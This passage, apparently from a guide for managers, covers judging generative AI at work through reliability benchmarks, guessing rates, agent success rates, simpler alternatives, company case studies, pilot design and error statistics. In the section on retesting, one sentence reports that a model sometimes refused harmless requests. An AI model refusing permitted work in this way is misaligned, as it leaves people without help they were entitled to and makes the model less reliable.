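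### Benchmarks

Most benchmarks measure how often a model gets a question right on one try, but a company may need the right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and each family repeats one task with different details. On the strictest measure, a model has to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 right answers in all. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on one try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. The last column of the table shows what each model would have scored if its errors had fallen at random.

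| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, if errors fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scores less than 7 points below GPT-6.2 Astra when each model gets one try, but 29 points below when they have to be right every time. A manager comparing the usual one-try scores would think the two models almost equally reliable.

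Every model did much better than it would have if its errors were random, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Asking a chatbot the same thing twice is therefore a weak check, because it may give the same wrong answer both times. One good result on a sample document is also weak evidence, because when one of the better models failed somewhere in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four questions. An organisation's own test needs many different documents as well as several runs of each.

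The benchmark also gives a rough idea of which tasks need caution. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. On the strict measure, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text and between 64% and 89% on questions with pictures. Drafting a letter from typed notes is probably a safer use than counting stock in a photograph, although most people would find the counting easier. The types of question that people found hard tended to be easy for the models, so intuition is a poor way to choose tasks.

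Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their results overstate how often current models fail at ordinary easy requests. A model's rank on a general test is also not enough to show whether it suits a particular job. Claude Haiku 5.5 came sixteenth of the 18, so anyone choosing from the table would have rejected it, but it is the model that made no errors in Lijo's 140 financial briefs.

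Another benchmark tests whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) began with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs it, takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and reports the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the firm put this share at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

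These rates cover only the questions a model does not answer correctly, so they differ from the share of all its answers that are wrong. If two models each answer 60 questions in 100 correctly, one that guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 24 wrong answers, or 28% of the answers a user sees, while one that guesses on 11% gives about four, or 7%. The difference matters a great deal to an employee who asks about a tax threshold and cannot easily check the answer, but much less to one who pastes in a report and asks for a summary, since the facts are on the page.

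A low guessing rate isn't enough either, because a model that declined every question would never guess wrongly but would be useless. Early in the autumn, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate and got 67% right. Where knowledge matters, Artificial Analysis advises choosing a model for the demands of the use case rather than for its general performance. A company can apply this by including some unanswerable questions in its own test, such as a request for a clause that the contract doesn't contain.

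Success rates from real work are more informative than either benchmark, though few companies publish them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that its researchers handed to coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs (the long computations that produce models) for problems, and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The staff, company and kind of agent were the same for both, so a single success rate for "AI in research" would have hidden a difference that managers needed to know about.

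Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% success rate as agents failing at three-quarters of these tasks. Those failures include attempts that needed some human help, so the rate doesn't mean that nobody should delegate the tasks. Even if every failure meant starting again, delegating could save time. For a three-hour task that needs 10 minutes of instructions and 20 of checking, the break-even formula gives an average saving of 112 minutes with an agent that succeeds 79% of the time, and 15 minutes with one that succeeds 25% of the time. If checking took 45 minutes, using the less successful agent would lose 10 minutes on average. The price of the computing could also outweigh a small saving.

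The rates apply only to tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and would probably be lower for other tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better models and better decisions about what to delegate could both explain the rise. Better decisions would be encouraging evidence that people learn from experience which tasks suit an agent. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by giving its current agents a sample of the tasks its staff delegated in March.

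### Simpler tools

Even a reliable chatbot may be the wrong choice if something simpler does the job. A fixed rule is better when a few known facts settle a question, such as whether a customer is still within a 30-day refund period. An auditor can also read the rule and see why a customer was refused. Search is better when someone needs the exact wording of a policy, because it returns the clause itself and can't invent one. Ordinary software is better at adding up columns and sorting records. A small specialised model is often better when a company has to make the same kind of judgement millions of times and has plenty of past examples, as with spam filtering.

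*When Not to Use Generative AI*, guidance from the consultancy Gartner, sorts uses in a similar way. Gartner rates generative AI as highly useful for producing content, for conversational interfaces and for finding knowledge, and as somewhat useful for classification and recommendations. It rates the technology as hardly useful for forecasting, planning and decision models, where it prefers optimisation software or ordinary machine learning. Its most practical advice is to try a simpler technique first, since this is often cheaper, less risky and easier to understand.

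Gartner gives no measurements, and its categories are too broad to decide individual cases. For example, "classification" covers both sorting invoices by supplier, which a rule can do, and working out what an angry customer wants, which a language model does well. Some of the advice is also becoming out of date. Gartner says generative AI is a poor fit for exact calculations, but many chatbots can now do these correctly by writing and running a short program.

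An organisation can often combine a language model with a simpler tool. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a technology company that uses a language model to sort customers' enquiries into categories. A simple program then sends everyone in a category the same prepared reply. The company didn't want the model to write the replies because it couldn't predict what the model would write. An employee can do something similar by asking a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula, checking it once and using it for years, instead of asking the chatbot for thousands of separate results, any of which might be wrong.

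The saving from a simpler tool has to cover the cost of setting it up:

tasks needed to break even = set-up cost / (chatbot's cost per task − simpler tool's cost per task)

If a programmer spends ten hours, at $100 an hour, writing rules that send customers' emails to the right team, the rules cost $1,000 to write and almost nothing to run. If a chatbot would do the same job for 2 cents an email, the rules pay for themselves after 50,000 emails, which takes a year at 200 each working day. If the chatbot also misdirects one more email in a hundred than the rules do, and each mistake wastes $5 of staff time, it effectively costs 7 cents an email and the rules pay for themselves after about 14,300. But if customers phrase things in ways the programmer didn't foresee, the rules may make those extra mistakes instead, and then they never pay for themselves. For a job that comes up twice a month,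 the chatbot is almost always cheaper because it needs no setting up.

Energy use is a weaker reason to avoid chatbots than people often suppose. *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) found that general-purpose models caused roughly 8 to 15 times the carbon emissions of a small specialised model on one text-sorting task. All of those models are now obsolete. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for more than 25,000 such requests costs a dollar, about the same as one minute of an employee's time at $60 an hour. The difference between the tools therefore matters for a system that handles millions of requests, but hardly at all for someone who sends twenty a day. Agents that work for hours use far more energy than a single text request.

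Price differences between models can be large, and the smaller model isn't always cheaper. Models write out reasoning before they answer, and vendors usually charge for the tokens this uses. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 at its highest setting used an average of 13,351 reasoning tokens per question. The larger Claude Fable 5.2 used 125 at its low setting and still scored higher on the strict measure (65.5% against 41.6%). This is an extreme case because it compares one model's highest setting with another's lowest, but it shows that a model with a low price per token can have a high price per answer.

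The right reasoning setting also depends on the task. Gemini 4 Neon was as reliable at its low setting as at its highest, and used about a twelfth as many reasoning tokens. With Gemini 4 Carbon, the low setting cut the strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 97.5% to 55.1%, but barely changed the score on questions about images. A company that chooses a setting without testing it could lose much of the accuracy to save a few cents, or pay for reasoning that makes no difference.

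### How companies chose their uses

The best recent account of how large companies choose where to use AI is an MIT study led by Armstrong and Shah, which covered more than 20 companies in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. Between 2023 and 2025, the researchers interviewed the people in charge of AI and, where they could, the people using it. The companies mostly used generative AI for three kinds of problem.

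| Problem | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Near-routine tasks keep skilled people from more valuable work | Drafting replies to patients' messages for a doctor to edit |
| Cafeteria | Someone has to gather knowledge from many colleagues | Drafting an investment firm's answers to a prospective client's questions |
| Learning curve | Newcomers take a long time to master a complicated field | Helping a factory technician find a fault in an unfamiliar machine |

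The type of problem affects who can safely use the tool. An experienced doctor can quickly see whether a draft reply is right, so checking takes little time. New technicians have the most to gain but may be unable to tell good advice from bad. Tools that save people from asking colleagues can also do harm that timesheets don't record. One financial company worried that its teams were collaborating less, and people learn what their colleagues know partly through conversations in the cafeteria.

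A large insurer, called Lambda in the study, received more than 300 proposals for uses of AI in 2023. A committee judged them by financial effect, regulation and the company's AI principles, and the insurer turned about thirty into working applications. We can't tell how well the committee chose, because nobody tested the rejected ideas. Lambda could have found out by piloting ten of them, picked at random. If several had proved worthwhile, that would have shown the screening was too strict.

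Lambda also gave thousands of employees a chatbot to use as they liked, after a ten-minute tutorial. The researchers found no company with a method for valuing this open-ended use. At first, companies often counted users and took high numbers as proof of success. After about a year, finance departments wanted to see a return, and companies started to ask what people did with the hours they saved. Many came to treat chatbot subscriptions as a normal expense, like computers. That is reasonable while a subscription costs less than an hour of someone's time each month, but it doesn't help companies find the uses that waste more than an hour a month.

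Giving staff open access to chatbots produced ideas that a committee would probably not have had. At one manufacturer, a mechanical engineer had struggled to learn programming from internet forums, where people were rude. The engineer then used a chatbot to write code for prototypes, and the company presented this as an example for others to follow.

Applications that lasted tended to address a problem the company had been trying to solve before generative AI arrived, and to combine a language model with other technology. They also often had support from people who knew the work well. An existing problem plausibly matters, because a hospital that already knows how long its doctors spend on notes can tell whether a tool reduces that time. But "lasted" means managers kept the application, and they may have kept some that didn't pay for themselves. The sample is also mostly large, established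 companies that were willing to talk, and many interviewees were managers with a stake in the projects.

The study's other lesson, persistence, is harder to apply. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb was prepared to shelve a tool for drafting applications for drug approval, but improved it in two-week rounds until it was ready for production. Giving up would have been a mistake in hindsight, but a team that spent a year on a hopeless idea would have felt just as committed, and would be less likely to appear in a study as a success. Setting a fixed number of rounds, with a target for each, would limit the loss without ending every project at its first bad result.

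Official guidance tends to start with uses to avoid. The UK government's *Generative AI Framework for HMG* (2024), since replaced by a broader playbook, warned departments against fully automated decisions and against using generative AI on its own where a mistake could harm someone's health or legal standing. It also warned against uses that need very fast responses, high accuracy or a full explanation of each result. The warnings about harm and explanation still hold, but the one about accuracy is now too broad for some tasks, as Lijo's briefs show. Questions about the task stay useful longer than a list of what AI can't do, and the evidence suggests five that a manager could ask before paying for a pilot.

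| Question | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Was this a problem before AI? | Staff have complained about it for years | Someone thought of it at an AI workshop |
| Could a rule, a search or a formula do it? | The requests vary too much | The same few facts always settle the answer |
| How long does a proper check take? | Minutes, for hours of work | As long as doing the task |
| What does an unnoticed error cost? | An awkward sentence | A wrong payment or an injury |
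| Does anyone need the result? | Someone already does the task by hand | Nobody would do it without AI |

Nobody seems to have tested whether the answers to questions like these predict which uses are worthwhile. A bad answer should prompt a closer look but doesn't justify a ban.

### Running a pilot

A pilot has to avoid the faults of the government trials, which mostly relied on volunteers and their own estimates of time saved. An insurer that wants to know whether a chatbot should draft its replies to complaints could run a pilot on the 400 complaints it receives over eight weeks. Software would record each complaint as it arrives, then choose at random whether the writer may use the chatbot. Recording complaints first would stop staff from holding back the ones they would rather answer with AI, as METR's programmers held back some of their tasks.

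The people testing a tool in a pilot should be ordinary staff. Armstrong and Shah report that most of the companies they studied tested tools on enthusiasts, and that a property company's pilot with its best brokers failed. Those brokers had long experience and many contacts, so they needed different things from the tool than their less experienced colleagues, who seemed to have more to gain.

The insurer times everyone who handles a letter, including the supervisor who approves it and anyone who later corrects it. These invented results show why timing all of them matters.

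| Average minutes per letter | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, including prompts and the writer's own checks | 30 | 17 |
| Supervisor's review | 5 | 9 |
| Corrections after sending | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 29 |

The writers save 13 minutes a letter, but the insurer saves only 7. If staff time costs $1 a minute, a licence costing $30 a month still pays for itself after five letters. The insurer should count every letter in the group to which the software assigned it, even if the writer ignored the chatbot or threw away its draft. Otherwise the results will leave out the failures. Graders who don't know which letters involved AI should score the quality, and the insurer should record how many customers write back. Using real complaints also helps the insurer avoid counting extra work as a gain, because each complaint needs a reply whether or not the writer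 has a chatbot.

The pilot has to be large enough for the saving to stand out from the ordinary variation between letters. With n letters in each group, the 95% margin of error is about:

margin = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(2/n)

If a pilot measures an average saving of 7 minutes per letter, and the time per letter has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, 200 letters in each group give a margin of error of about 4 minutes. The true saving is then probably between 3 and 11 minutes. With 20 letters in each group, about the size of many informal pilots, the margin is 12 minutes, and the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 5 minutes to a saving of 19.

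### Why 300 good outputs don't prove safety

Rare errors need a larger sample still. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the insurer checks 300 outputs and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. If it sends 5,000 letters a month, up to 50 of them could be wrong. The saving of 7 minutes a letter would then disappear if each error took 700 minutes, or about 12 hours, to correct. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the insurer would need 3,000 letters without an error. One error in 300 would raise the limit only to about 1.6%, which wouldn't ruin the case for the chatbot. The insurer should check the letters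 written by hand just as carefully.

The rule assumes that the checker finds every error. If checkers notice only half of them, the limit after 300 clean outputs is about 2%. The insurer can measure the share they catch by planting known errors. The outputs must also come from different cases. Thirty complaints answered ten times each make 300 outputs, but a model may get the same complaint wrong every time, as happened with many questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. For errors that repeat like this, the insurer has tested only 30 cases, so the limit is about 10%.

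An organisation can reject a bad use after checking far fewer outputs than it needs to approve a good one. If a chatbot fails on a fifth of letters, the chance that 20 letters will all be fine is about 1%. The insurer could therefore begin with 20, which takes an afternoon, and go on to a full pilot only if few of them fail. Staff can still try low-risk uses freely. An employee who wants help with their own emails, for example, doesn't need a randomised trial, because they see every output and a mistake does little harm. Checking 300 outputs at 5 minutes each takes 25 hours, which is justified for a use that will run thousands of times or whose errors will reach customers.

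### When models change faster than pilots finish

By the time an eight-week pilot has ended and been written up, the company may be using a different model. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models in their November paper came out after that. Before their main tests began, Google had started redirecting requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models they had used to select questions, to a successor. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

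This is a good reason not to treat one pilot as conclusive, but most of the work in a pilot can be reused. The insurer can keep its complaints and the graders' notes on what a correct reply must contain, and rerun the whole set whenever the model changes. Generating 300 new replies takes little time, and graders who already know the cases can check them faster. The insurer can also use the set to test whether a cheaper model or a simple template now does well enough.

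The test is worth rerunning even when the vendor promises an improvement. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon was more reliable than its flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because Opus sometimes refused harmless requests. The insurer should therefore compare the old and new models' results case by case. A new model that raises the number of correct replies from 270 to 279 may have fixed 15 and broken 6. Those 6 matter most if staff have stopped checking replies of that kind.

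Once every model gets nearly every case in a fixed set right, the test can no longer separate them, and someone has to add harder cases. When Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience in October, most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. The insurer should therefore report results on old and new cases separately. It should also withhold some cases from whoever writes the chatbot's instructions, because they may otherwise write instructions that suit the test better than the work. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions for a similar reason.

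Tests on stored complaints don't measure how people behave when they use the chatbot. Writers may check less carefully as the chatbot improves, and supervisors may spend less time on letters that look polished. To track this, the insurer could continue to choose one complaint in ten at random for staff to answer without the chatbot. It would give up the time saved on those letters, an average of 0.7 minutes per letter across the whole workload, but would always have an up-to-date comparison group.
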